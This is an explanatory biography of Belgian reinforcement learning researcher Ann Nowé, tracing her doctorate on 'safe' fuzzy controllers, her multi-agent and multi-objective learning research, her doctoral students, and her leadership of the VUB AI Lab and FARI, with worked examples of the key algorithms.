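# Ann Nowé's career, from her doctorate to head of the VUB Artificial Intelligence Lab

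## Education, doctorate and first research posts, 1987 to 1999

Ann Nowé is a Belgian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. She is a full professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-language university, and heads its Artificial Intelligence Lab. According to her staff page at the lab, she also coordinates PEER, an EU research project on how people and AI systems can make complex decisions together.

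In a profile published by VUB, Nowé recalls that numbers suited her far better than languages from an early age, and that she did much better in mathematics and science than in anything else except some sports. She studied mathematics at Ghent University with a minor in computer science, a popular subject then, and took her master's degree in 1987.

According to her curriculum vitae of June 2020, Nowé became a teaching assistant in VUB's Faculty of Engineering in 1988. She held the post until 1994 and wrote her doctoral thesis alongside it. As an assistant she had six years for the thesis instead of four, and she needed the extra time because she changed her topic about halfway through.

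She does not name the topic she gave up, but it may have been related to transformational implementation. The earliest entry in her publication list, dblp's *Ann Nowé*, is a 1989 conference paper with Viviane Jonckers, *An environment for knowledge based transformational implementation*. In transformational implementation, which has little to do with learning from experience, a programmer starts from a precise description of what a program should do and rewrites it step by step into code that runs efficiently.

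The change came out of a conference held at VUB in about 1991, judging by the dates of her assistantship. The subject did not really match her research, but she found the courage to ask the organisers whether she could attend for free, and they agreed. During one of the sessions she had the idea for a new thesis. In the VUB profile she describes it as a response to some of the speakers, with whom she "fundamentally disagreed", but she does not name them or explain the disagreement.

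Her doctoral supervisor, Jonckers, let her switch. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Jonckers as her only adviser. Nowé says she is still grateful for the decision, since reinforcement learning was little known at the time and Jonckers did not know the field herself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 slide presentation on four decades of research at the lab, Nowé and Manderick trace the field's roots to Alan Turing's ideas about pleasure and pain in 1948. They date Q-learning, probably its best-known method, to Chris Watkins's work of 1989, about two years before Nowé took the subject up.

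### How reinforcement learning works

A reinforcement learning program, usually called an agent, acts repeatedly in an environment. At each step it observes the *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. Nowé and Manderick use an epidemic as their example. The state describes the epidemic at that moment, a possible action is a full lockdown, and the reward depends on how many people are in hospital afterwards and on the damage to the economy. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent has to find the policy that brings in the most reward over the long run, so a lockdown may be the right choice even if its immediate reward is low.

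The agent has to find out which action is correct by trying, because nobody tells it. This creates a problem that doesn't arise when a program learns from labelled examples. Suppose a government can close schools, restaurants or non-essential shops, and the effect of each measure varies slightly from one trial to the next. After a few trials, one measure will have the best average. The agent can stick with it (*exploitation*) or keep testing the others (*exploration*), which lowers reward in the short run but may reveal that the early leader was just lucky. An agent that never explores can settle permanently on a poor action.

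Q-learning handles delayed consequences by keeping a number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step the agent corrects one of these estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience can shift the estimate.

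A small grid from a later talk makes this concrete. Nowé, in *When RL and Control meet*, shows an agent that must walk to the top right corner of a field of 20 by 20 cells. Each step has a reward of −1, and entering one of the muddy cells near the middle has a reward of −10. Now suppose (the remaining numbers are made up for illustration) that the agent stands just to the left of the mud, partway through its learning. It currently values going right at −6 and going up at −7, so right looks better. It goes right and gets −10. From the muddy cell, its best estimate for any next move is −5. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the update runs as follows:

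- Reward plus discounted future: −10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −14.5
- Difference from the old estimate: −14.5 − (−6) = −8.5
- New estimate for going right: −6 + 0.5 × (−8.5) = −10.25

Going up, still valued at −7, is now the better choice. After many such corrections, the agent in Nowé's example walks around the mud, and in most other cells it learns that up and right are equally good.

Reinforcement learning would understandably appeal to a mathematician. In the VUB profile, Nowé says the field draws on psychology, particularly operant conditioning (learning through reward and punishment), but also has strong links with optimal control and stochastic approximation. Stochastic approximation estimates an unknown quantity from noisy measurements by adjusting a running estimate slightly after each one. Q-learning updates its estimates in this way, which is why people can prove results about when it converges.

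### Fuzzy controllers

The other half of the thesis was fuzzy control. A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine or process in a desired state, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Engineers classically design controllers from equations that describe the process, but a fuzzy controller starts from rules in words, such as "if the angle is small, push gently". An angle can be small to any degree between 0 and 1, and several rules can apply at once, each to its own degree.

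As an illustration, take a heater with two rules. The first is "if the room is cold, set the heater to 2" and the second is "if the room is warm, set the heater to 0". At some temperature the room counts as cold to degree 0.7 and as warm to degree 0.3. The controller weights each rule's output by the degree to which the rule applies:

(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 1.4

So it sets the heater to 1.4. If the room warms slightly, the weights and the output shift slightly, so two crude rules produce smooth behaviour.

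By the early 1990s fuzzy control was an established engineering technique with several variants. Tzafestas (1994) surveyed a number of them in *Fuzzy systems and fuzzy expert control*, including "self-organizing" controllers. The interest in that last type is understandable, because an engineer can usually write a first set of rules quickly but then takes much longer to tune them by hand. Reinforcement learning was a promising way to automate the tuning, since it needed only some measure of the results, not examples of correct control actions. Nowé saw this, and researchers whose work NASA published were also combining the two techniques at about the same time.

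Fuzzy rules can also help Q-learning handle continuous values. A table can hold the Q-values for the 400-cell grid above, but not for every angle of a swinging pole, because there are infinitely many. A few overlapping fuzzy categories cover the whole range, so the program needs to learn only a few numbers per rule. In fuzzy Q-learning, which Nowé's group later used, the program typically divides each correction among the rules in proportion to how strongly they applied. With the heater's weights, a correction of 0.5 would change the first rule's value by 0.35 and the second's by 0.15.

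### The doctorate: learning a "safe" controller

Nowé's first paper on her new subject was *A self-tuning robust fuzzy controller* (Nowé, 1992). In the abstract, she presents a learning algorithm that builds a "fuzzy control model" for a given control problem. The model is a set of rules in words that an engineer can use directly as a controller. She says the model also holds important information about how controllable the system is, and that it allows for the controller's physical constraints. The abstract does not mention reinforcement learning by name.

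Both claims came back in the later work. A system is controllable, roughly, if the available controls can steer it from its current state to the state where it should be. The physical constraints are the limits of the equipment, such as a motor's maximum force or how far a valve opens. Whether a system is controllable depends partly on these limits. For example, suppose a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving back and forth (again an illustration, not necessarily one Nowé used). A weak motor can bring the pole back if it leans by a few degrees, but not if it leans by forty, whatever rules the controller follows. From a rule base that reflects this difference, an engineer can learn something about the machine as well as how to run it.

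In the same year, Nowé became a visiting researcher in the Aeronautical Department of Queen Mary and Westfield College, London, on a British Council scholarship. The visit lasted until 1994 and overlapped with her VUB assistantship. The college was a good place to study fuzzy control. T. J. Procyk had completed a doctoral thesis there in 1977 on a self-organising controller, and with Ebrahim Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy control, he had developed an early method for generating and adapting fuzzy rules automatically. There is no sign that Nowé worked with either of them. Her co-author from these years was Ranjan Vepa, an aerospace engineer who taught at Queen Mary.

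Their joint paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Algorithm based on "Safety"*, appeared in 1993 in the proceedings of a conference on fuzzy logic in artificial intelligence. In the abstract, Nowé and Vepa (1993) propose a concept of "safety", covering both cost and performance, which their algorithm learns iteratively and then uses to produce the fuzzy controller. As in the 1992 paper, the resulting model is closely related to the controllability of the system and respects the physical limits of the controller. The abstract gives no formula for safety and no test results, so it does not show how well the controllers worked or whether they beat the alternatives.

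"Safe" is therefore a control engineer's word here, unrelated to the risks from advanced AI now discussed as AI safety. Other reinforcement learning researchers used it similarly at the time. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto and colleagues worried that an agent might harm itself while exploring, and noted that unsafe results were often modelled as "failure states" that the agent should not reach. They used prior knowledge of the problem to choose a set of actions that made most bad policies impossible from the start, which works only if somebody has that knowledge. Nowé and Vepa instead had the algorithm learn what was safe, although such a program may do unsafe things while it is still learning.

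Nowé later combined both ideas. In a later talk, Nowé described a system that starts by behaving like a PID controller, a standard type that reacts to the size of an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Fuzzy Q-learning gradually improves on that behaviour, while the PID controller remains as a backup that can overrule a potentially unsafe action.

She received her doctorate from VUB's Faculty of Sciences in 1994, in collaboration with Queen Mary and Westfield College. The title of her thesis, *The synthesis of 'safe' fuzzy controllers based on reinforcement learning*, includes the themes of both papers. *Ann Nowé*, a short biography on the website of FARI, the Brussels AI institute where she is academic director, places the thesis at the intersection of computer science, control theory and mathematics (specifically numerical analysis and stochastic approximation). Her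 switch to a new topic had therefore not taken her very far from her degree.

### Postdoctoral posts, 1994 to 1999

Nowé stayed in VUB's Faculty of Engineering after the doctorate. Her curriculum vitae lists two postdoctoral posts, the first funded by VUB from 1994 to 1997 and the second by the Flemish research fund FWO from 1997 to 1999. In the FARI biography, she is a "research assistant" before the doctorate and a "senior research assistant" for the three years after it. The periods match, so the two sources seem to differ only in job titles.

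dblp lists nothing by her between the 1993 paper and 1998. This is weak evidence of a pause, since dblp covers computer science and could easily miss work in engineering journals or at smaller workshops.

The first of two papers from 1998, *Sugeno, Mamdani, and fuzzy Mamdani controllers put in a uniform interpolation framework*, continues the line of the thesis. Nowé's paper treats the types of controller in its title as forms of interpolation, which means filling in values between known points. The heater controller interpolates when it arrives at 1.4 from rules that specify only 2 and 0. Each of its rules ends in a number, as in the simplest Sugeno controllers, whereas a rule in a Mamdani controller ends in another fuzzy term, such as "high", which the controller must still convert into a number.

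The second, *Q-learning for adaptive load based routing*, written with Kris Steenhaut, Mohamed Fakir and Katja Verbeeck, is about choosing routes for traffic in communication networks as the load on the connections changes. In 1999 Nowé and Verbeeck wrote *Formalizing the Ant Algorithms in Terms of Reinforcement Learning*. Ant algorithms use many simple agents to search for good routes. The agents leave numerical trails for one another, much as ants lay scent, so that later agents tend to follow the paths that worked. With that paper, Nowé's work had moved from a single controller learning to run a single machine to many agents whose actions affect one another. VUB appointed her assistant professor the same year.

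## Research, collaborators and doctoral students

Nowé became an associate professor in 2004 and a full professor in 2012. Her curriculum vitae lists all three of her professorial posts as 90% in the Faculty of Sciences and Bioengineering Sciences and 10% in the Faculty of Engineering, which means she had returned mostly to the sciences after eleven years in engineering.

Nowé led the Computational Modeling Lab (COMO) with Bernard Manderick, and it later merged with the university's AI Lab. FRIS's *Computational Modelling*, an undated profile on the Flemish research portal, gives the group's size as about ten doctoral students on average. The profile probably dates from about 2006, since it mentions a 2005 workshop as the previous edition. One of COMO's two research tracks was machine learning for data mining. The other was evolution and learning in multi-agent systems, including how cooperation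 can emerge among individuals competing for limited resources. The group often used telecom networks as a test case, because each agent in a network has to act on limited information, and messages between agents arrive late and take resources to send.

### Learning among other learners

Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the environment's rules stay fixed and the agent tries every action often enough in every situation. A second learner breaks the first condition, because each agent's reward then depends on what the other does, and the other keeps changing its behaviour. Tuyls and Nowé's (2005) survey of the problem, *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes two extreme responses. An agent can ignore the others and lose the guarantee, or it can learn values for every combination of the agents' actions. The second option is mathematically safe,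 but it requires each agent to know what all the others are doing, which defeats much of the purpose of a distributed system.

COMO built its approach on learning automata, which are about the simplest learners there are. A learning automaton stores only a probability for each action. In the version that mattered most to the group, "reward–inaction", the automaton changes its probabilities after a success and leaves them alone after a failure. If action i succeeds, the update is:

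pᵢ ← pᵢ + a (1 − pᵢ), and pⱼ ← pⱼ − a pⱼ for every other action j

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. Say an automaton chooses among three network routes, each with probability 1/3, and a is 0.1. If the first route works, its probability rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.3 each.

Tuyls and Nowé cite an older theorem that makes this rule appealing for multi-agent work. Several automata that use the rule can converge, without communicating, to a pure Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no agent gains by switching alone. The equilibrium isn't always a good outcome. In the survey's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always the better reply, so in the only equilibrium both players defect and get 1 each.

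Katja Verbeeck, Nowé and others at VUB developed exploring selfish reinforcement learning, a technique that helps agents look beyond the first equilibrium they reach. The agents play selfishly until they settle on an equilibrium, then each removes its current action from its options and they start again. After several rounds they compare the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would settle on defecting, drop it, try cooperating and find that it gives them a higher reward. Tuyls and Nowé report that these agents reached the best joint outcome in every game in a comparison of several techniques. However, the agents were slow, and someone had to set the length of each round in advance. Surprisingly, in one game in the comparison, agents that ignored each other did better than agents that told each other their actions.

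Karl Tuyls worked on the path that such learners take before they settle. He received his doctorate from VUB in 2004, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Karl Tuyls* page lists Manderick as his first adviser and Nowé as his second. His tool was evolutionary game theory, in which a population contains several strategies and each one spreads if it earns more than the average. The replicator equation expresses this:

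dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and A is the table of payoffs. (Ax)ᵢ is what strategy i earns against the current population, and x·Ax is the population's average. The economists Börgers and Sarin had shown in 1997 that a simple learning rule follows this equation if the learner makes very many, very small adjustments. Tuyls and colleagues showed that their rule was a reward–inaction automaton, and in 2003, with Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts, he derived the corresponding equation for Q-learning. The 2005 survey gives it for two players:

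dxᵢ/dt = α τ xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] + α xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ / xᵢ)

Now xᵢ is the probability that the first player chooses action i, and y holds the second player's probabilities. The learning rate is α. The parameter τ sets how strongly a player favours actions with high Q-values, so a low τ means more exploration. The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by ατ. It represents *selection*, which makes actions more likely if their reward is above the player's average. The second term represents *mutation*, which corresponds to exploration. It raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, regardless of their rewards.

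The two terms can have opposite effects, as when both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect with probability 0.9. Defecting then earns 1.4 on average and cooperating 0.3, so the player's overall average is 1.29. For defecting, the selection term is about 0.10ατ and the mutation term about −0.20α. With τ = 1 the sum is negative, so the player will defect less often even though defecting pays more. With τ = 3 it is positive, so the player will defect more often, moving towards the equilibrium. A designer can therefore use the equation to predict where two learners will settle without running them.

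The derivation covers two players in a game with a single state, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Tuyls and Nowé named incomplete information and large state spaces as unsolved problems. Nowé's contributions to this line of research were the survey and a 2003 paper with Tuyls, Heytens and Manderick, in which they reversed the method by starting with the dynamics they wanted and building a learning algorithm to produce them.

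Tuyls later moved to Hasselt, Maastricht and Eindhoven, and became a full professor at Liverpool in 2013, according to the University of Liverpool's *Prof Karl Tuyls*. His connection with Nowé continued, and both are listed as advisers of Nyree Lemmens, who received a doctorate from Maastricht in 2011.

### Several objectives at once

Nowé also studied agents with more than one goal. An engineer may want a sensor network to save energy and respond quickly, but usually no policy is best at both. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs worth considering.

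The easy method is to give each objective a weight, add up the weighted scores and run ordinary Q-learning on the total. For example, three policies might score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never has the highest total and the method never returns it, even for a user who wants a balanced compromise.

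Flipping a coin to choose between the two extreme policies gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, but any single run follows only one of the extremes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) discusses a medical example in which the objectives are a drug's effect and the severity of its side effects. A mixture of two extreme treatments may look fine on average across many patients and still be unacceptable for each one.

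Kristof Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of score vectors for each state and action in place of one number. The difficulty is in updating it. When the agent learns more about the next state, vectors appear in that state's set or drop out of it, and there is no telling which old vector matches which new one. Their solution was to store two things separately: the average immediate reward R(s, a), and the set ND(s, a) of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. The program adds them only when it needs the result:

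Qset(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(s, a)

The symbol ⊕ means adding R(s, a) to every vector in the set. In the paper's example, with γ = 1, an action has the immediate reward (0.2, 0.0) and leads to a state that offers (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.6). Its set is then (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). The separation also helps the agent follow the policy the user has chosen. If the user wants (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes this action, subtracts the expected immediate reward of (0.2, 0.0), and looks in the next state for the action worth (2.0, 0.4). Without this tracking, the agent could pick a reasonable-looking action at every step and still end up with a dominated policy.

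Van Moffaert and Nowé tested the algorithm on three small artificial problems, averaging over 50 runs. They designed one, the Pyramid, in which the agent sometimes slipped at random and the front was a straight line. Another, the Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure, had three objectives and a convex front. The most informative was Deep Sea Treasure, an existing benchmark in which a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it reaches. Its front is non-convex, like the example with (4, 4), and has ten policies. Ten runs with evenly spaced weights found only the two extreme policies, which reach a treasure worth 1 after one step and a treasure worth 124 after nineteen. Pareto Q-learning learned more slowly at first but overtook all the single-policy methods, and its best variant found all ten policies.

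This is good but narrow evidence. Van Moffaert and Nowé argued that Pareto Q-learning converges but did not prove it. The algorithm needs a table of states, tasks that end, and enough visits to every state and action, and its sets grow with the size of the Pareto front. Later work at VUB addressed some of these limits. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, replaced the table with a neural network, and *Distributional Multiobjective Decision Making* (2023) extended Pareto Q-learning from average scores to whole distributions of outcomes. Willem Röpke's VUB thesis (2026) breaks the search for a Pareto front into single-objective problems that established methods can solve. Researchers still cite the 2014 paper, for example in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026).

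### Guarantees and explanation

Nowé wrote her thesis on "safe" controllers when reinforcement learning used tables and simple approximations. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores what it learns in a large neural network, can handle far bigger problems but loses the convergence proofs. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez make this point in the introduction to *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), and cite a 1994 work by Nowé as an example of an algorithm that had a guarantee in some continuous environments.

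Florent Delgrange defended his doctorate, a joint degree of VUB and the University of Antwerp, on 20 August 2024. Nowé and Guillermo Pérez supervised it (VUB, 2024). He aimed to make *model checking* work on deep reinforcement learning. A model checker is a program that examines every possible course of events in a system and computes, for example, the exact probability that a robot reaches its goal without a collision. It needs an explicit and fairly small description of the system, which is not available when an agent learns in an unknown environment.

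The method in the 2021 paper provides that description. The agent first learns a policy by any deep learning method. A second neural network then uses the policy's behaviour to learn a small model with a finite number of states, along with a simplified copy of the policy that runs in both the model and the real environment. Delgrange and his promotors measure how far the model's rewards and transitions differ from the real ones, and use this to calculate a limit on how far results in the model can differ from those in the real environment. The model checker analyses the small model, and the limit shows how far its findings apply to the real environment.

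The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is below a stated bound with high probability. It rests on three main assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to the same collection of states (any task that restarts after each attempt qualifies). Rewards must be bounded, and the model must never merge states with different labels, such as "collision" and "no collision". The bound is an average over the states the policy visits, so it is a weak assurance about rare situations. The method does not make a bad policy safe, but it lets the engineer find out that the policy is bad before using it.

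Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, moved from checking controllers to building them. They divided an environment into "rooms" and trained policies to leave each room safely by a given door. A planner then chose which policy to use in each room, based on the estimated chances of success. The method requires a known map of the rooms and a simulator of each room for training. In a grid with moving obstacles, a standard deep reinforcement learning method failed to find a policy that reached the target, even with extra hints in the reward. With the planner, the agent reached the target with high probability, and its success rates were close to those predicted.

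Glenn Ceusters defended his thesis on 24 June 2025, with Maarten Messagie and Nowé as supervisors, according to VUB's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control in Multi-Energy Systems* (2025). Multi-energy systems combine, say, electricity, heat and storage. Their usual controllers plan ahead with a detailed model that engineers must build first. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this model but may break physical limits, so Ceusters put a safety layer between the agent and the equipment. The layer replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For example, if a house may draw 10 kW from the grid and already uses 4 kW, and the agent tries to charge a battery at 8 kW, the layer cuts the charging to 6 kW.

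Unlike Delgrange's work, this approach is meant to guarantee that the agent respects the limits at every step, even while it is still learning. The guarantee depends on how accurately the layer describes the limits and on the quality of its measurements. *Real-world validation* is one of the thesis's listed contributions. One test, described in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), took place in a home energy system. The energy manager made a decision every 15 minutes, and the layer checked it every 5 seconds. The layer enforced only the electrical balance and the grid limit.

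In October 2025 Delgrange and Nowé began a one-year project to combine reinforcement learning with *reactive synthesis*, with Nowé as promotor, according to VUB's research portal. Reactive synthesis starts from a model of the environment and a goal written in logic, such as "eventually deliver the package and never hit anybody", and builds a policy that provably meets the goal. The proof holds only if the model is right, and the search becomes impractical when the model is large. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out how an agent might learn such a model and verify it at the same time. If a warehouse robot found a shortcut that it had rarely visited, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified, because there might be forklifts there. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it offers no new guarantee yet.

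Interpretable models have been a smaller part of Nowé's research. Isel Grau's 2020 thesis was about a "grey-box" classifier, which combines an accurate but opaque model with one that people can read. She and Nowé also used an interpretable classifier to predict cancer stages. Nowé had a research grant for interpretable reinforcement learning from 2019 to 2022.

### Students and colleagues

In her CV, Nowé counts 25 doctorates completed under her supervision by June 2020. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only four (Tuyls, Lemmens, Roxana Rădulescu and Delgrange), but it relies on people sending in names, so the CV is the better guide. The list below includes only doctorates for which a university or the Genealogy Project names her as a supervisor.

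| Doctorate | Year | Subject | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Tuyls | 2004 | Learning and evolutionary game theory | Bernard Manderick |
| Nyree Lemmens | 2011 | (Maastricht) | Karl Tuyls |
| Pieter Libin | 2020 | Controlling epidemics | Philippe Lemey |
| Isel Grau | 2020 | Interpretable classifiers | Maria Matilde Garcia Lorenzo |
| Denis Steckelmacher | 2020 | Learning on real robots | None listed |
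| Timothy Verstraeten | 2021 | Wind farm control | Jan Helsen |
| Roxana Rădulescu | 2021 | Several agents with several objectives | None listed |
| Alexandre Renaux | 2023 | Diseases caused by several genes | Tom Lenaerts |
| Eugenio Bargiacchi | 2024 | Large multi-agent systems | Diederik Roijers |
| Edna Milgo | 2024 | Statistical sampling methods | Bernard Manderick, Peter Waiganjo Wagacha |
| Nixon Ronoh | 2024 | Statistical sampling methods | Bernard Manderick, Ambrose Kiprop |
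| Florent Delgrange | 2024 | Verifying learned policies | Guillermo Pérez |
| Glenn Ceusters | 2025 | Safe control of energy systems | Maarten Messagie |

Ten of these came after the CV's count, bringing the total to at least 35 by June 2025. Most of the names come from the doctorate lists of VUB's computer science department. Hélène Plisnier, who finished in 2023, is probably another, since FRIS's *Ann Nowe* page lists her thesis under both their names.

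Several of her doctoral students stayed at VUB. Libin, whose thesis was about using reinforcement learning to choose measures against epidemics, is now a lecturer there. Since October 2025 he has led a project to prepare hospitals for the next respiratory pandemic, with Nowé as co-promotor. Rădulescu combined the first two lines of work by studying what happens when several agents each have several goals. By 2024 she was at Utrecht University as well as VUB. Steckelmacher is a guest professor at VUB. In 2019 he, Plisnier and Nowé won a prize for demonstrating a motorised wheelchair that learned to move through a crowd.

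Roijers, Lenaerts and Bram Vanderborght were colleagues of Nowé. Roijers advised on the 2014 Pareto paper and later supervised Bargiacchi with her. Lenaerts, who holds posts at VUB and the Université libre de Bruxelles, had worked with her since at least 2002, first on cooperation among learning agents and later on finding combinations of genes that cause disease. Vanderborght's joint papers with her are about robots, including one from 2025 on guiding an agent while it learns.

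Peter Vrancx, now a guest professor at VUB, wrote a 2012 book chapter on game theory and multi-agent learning with Nowé and Yann-Michaël De Hauwere. He and Anna Harutyunyan also worked with her on *options*, ready-made pieces of behaviour such as "go to the door" that an agent can use as single actions. Tim Brys helped to design the three-objective treasure problem. Axel Abels shared a best paper award with Lenaerts, Nowé and Vito Trianni in 2020. Nowé's CV does not show whether Vrancx, Harutyunyan, Brys, Abels or Van Moffaert took a doctorate under her. According to the CV, former students went to universities including Delft, Eindhoven and Maastricht, and to companies including Google DeepMind.

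According to her CV, Nowé published 260 papers in the ten years to 2020, 37 of them at top conferences or in leading journals. In 2024 the FRIS portal listed 253 for her whole career, so it must omit many of the papers she counts.

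## Leading the VUB AI Lab

Luc Steels founded the VUB AI Lab in December 1983, more than three years before Nowé received her degree in Ghent. The lab describes itself as the first AI lab on the European mainland, for example in *The AI Lab celebrated its 40th anniversary in royal fashion*. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a lab, since Alain Colmerauer's artificial intelligence group in Marseille developed the programming language Prolog in the early 1970s.

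Under Steels, the researchers built robots, software agents and knowledge systems, which are programs that reason with facts and rules supplied by human experts. They also studied how language could have evolved. According to FRIS, their main hypothesis was that language arose and became complex through cultural evolution, which they investigated by simulating populations of agents that play "language games". In a typical game, one agent uses a word for an object and another guesses which object the word refers to. Both then adjust their vocabularies depending on whether the guess was right. After many games between different pairs, the whole population can end up with the same words without any agent being in charge. The researchers also worked from the bottom up on robots, starting with very simple machines inspired by animals and making them more complex step by step.

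### The merger and the headship

Nowé came to the lab through its merger with COMO, the group she led with Manderick. Both labs studied groups of interacting agents. VUB's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, an undated page of the computer science department, describes two main groups after the merger. One worked on robotics and the evolution of language, and the other continued COMO's research.

The merger almost certainly took place between about 2006, when COMO still had its own profile on FRIS, and October 2018, by which time Nowé was formally responsible for the AI research group. The departmental page says only that it happened "recently".

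It is also hard to say exactly when she took charge. FRIS lists her as "responsible" for the group from 1 October 2018, but she did not lead it alone at first. ELIXIR Belgium's undated *Artificial Intelligence Lab* names both Nowé and Manderick as heads, and her CVs of 2020 and 2021 list her as co-director. Their presentation of 30 March 2022 lists Nowé as "Director" and Manderick as "Former Co-Director". Most likely, they ran the lab together, with Nowé formally responsible for it from October 2018, and she became sole director in 2021 or early 2022. Manderick is now an emeritus professor.

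### Teaching, companies and the public

The first large addition in these years was the AI Experience Centre, which opened to companies, policymakers and the public in 2019. Nowé initiated it, according to her VUB AI Lab staff page. Several VUB groups run it together, including specialists in law, ethics and the social effects of technology. Visitors can try about twenty prototypes, such as exoskeletons, the self-driving wheelchair that Nowé's group worked on, and a virtual reality maze that demonstrates reinforcement learning. The centre also sells training and advice, including workshops in which companies look for ways AI might be useful to them.

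In the academic year 2022–2023 the lab started a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence, the first in Flanders according to the VUB AI Lab. (VUB is in Brussels but belongs to the Flemish system of higher education.)

By then the lab had also formed a consortium with two other VUB groups. Digital Mathematics works on the mathematical foundations of data science, and the Data Analytics Lab on its use in business. The university calls the consortium a Group of Excellence in Applied Research (GEAR). It began on 1 January 2022, according to FRIS's *IOF GEAR*, and one of its aims is to help organisations judge AI products, for example through audits and second opinions. The proposal was for €200,000 a year from 2022 to 2026. Its targets were 30% growth in EU projects, twice as much work with industry and government, 60% more revenue from advice and workshops, and relations with 50 more companies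 or organisations.

The lab seems to have grown under Nowé, although the figures are hard to compare. An undated profile from about 2019, *Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, gives it 60 researchers, 11 of them professors. Nowé and Manderick's presentation of March 2022 gives 87 researchers and 12 professors, with five active EU projects, 14 active industry-funded projects and 60 collaborations with companies over the previous three years. But VUB's brochure *77326 XTRA_ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE LAB* uses the same staff numbers for the whole consortium, so some of the increase may come from counting the two partner groups. The core is much smaller. In March 2026, VUB AI Lab's *Researchers & staff* listed four professors besides Nowé, one of them her former doctoral student Libin, plus four "cross-faculty" professors from the partner groups.

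Much of the applied work uses methods that Nowé had studied for years. In one example from the 2022 presentation, learning agents schedule departures at a busy airport. They have to get as many planes as possible away on time while limiting fuel consumption and noise, so the task combines several agents with several objectives. In simulations of John F. Kennedy and Charles de Gaulle airports, the agents did significantly better on departures than a human controller who used traditional rules of thumb. The slides don't include the size of the improvement, and a simulator leaves out many of the difficulties of a real airport. Other projects dealt with weaving machines and the charging of electric cars.

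Nowé has also brought in public research money. FRIS lists 56 projects under her name, including a one-year project from November 2020 on using AI to support policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, and TAILOR, an EU project on trustworthy AI.

The lab celebrated its 40th anniversary on 19 December 2023 at the Royal Library of Belgium. Steels returned with an exhibition about the lab in the 1990s and a lecture on fundamental AI research. He argued that although AI has mature applications, people still understand little about intelligence, including the role of self-reflection and awareness.

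### FARI

Nowé also has responsibilities at FARI, the AI Institute for the Common Good. VUB and ULB, its French-language counterpart in Brussels, founded the institute in 2021. It connects ten research groups in AI, data and robotics, with about 300 researchers in total, and tries to put their work to use in Brussels. VUB's *With FARI, the Brussels government is investing in artificial intelligence* lists health, the environment, mobility and energy as the main areas.

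Most of FARI's early funding came from Belgium's post-pandemic recovery plan, but sources give different amounts. The same VUB article mentions a €5.1 million grant from Innoviris, the Brussels research funder. VUB's *FARI receives €10 million relaunch funds to boost artificial intelligence in Brussels* reports €10 million over four years, and the European Commission's *FARI AI for the Common Good Institute* puts the contribution from the EU's recovery fund at €9.91 million. The two larger figures presumably refer to the same money, and the Innoviris grant was probably part of it. With this budget, FARI completed four pilot projects in 2022, which used AI to simplify public administration.

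Nowé and Hugues Bersini of ULB led FARI's Scientific Board, according to FARI's *Manifesto & Code of Conduct*. The heads of the ten groups reviewed and approved the manifesto, which commits the institute to research inspired by freedom, equality and solidarity. Hans De Canck of VUB and Carl Mörch of ULB co-managed the institute, so Nowé's role appears to have been mainly scientific.

Her exact title at FARI is less clear. The VUB AI Lab calls her FARI's academic director, but her FARI biography lists her as "Lead Scientific Advisor (VUB)". Her long-standing collaborator Tom Lenaerts writes on his own page that he has been the academic director since 2024. He works mainly at ULB, so each university may have its own director. Alternatively, Lenaerts may have taken over the title without the lab updating Nowé's page. FARI's own wording is the safer choice for her present position.

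### Present posts and the PEER project

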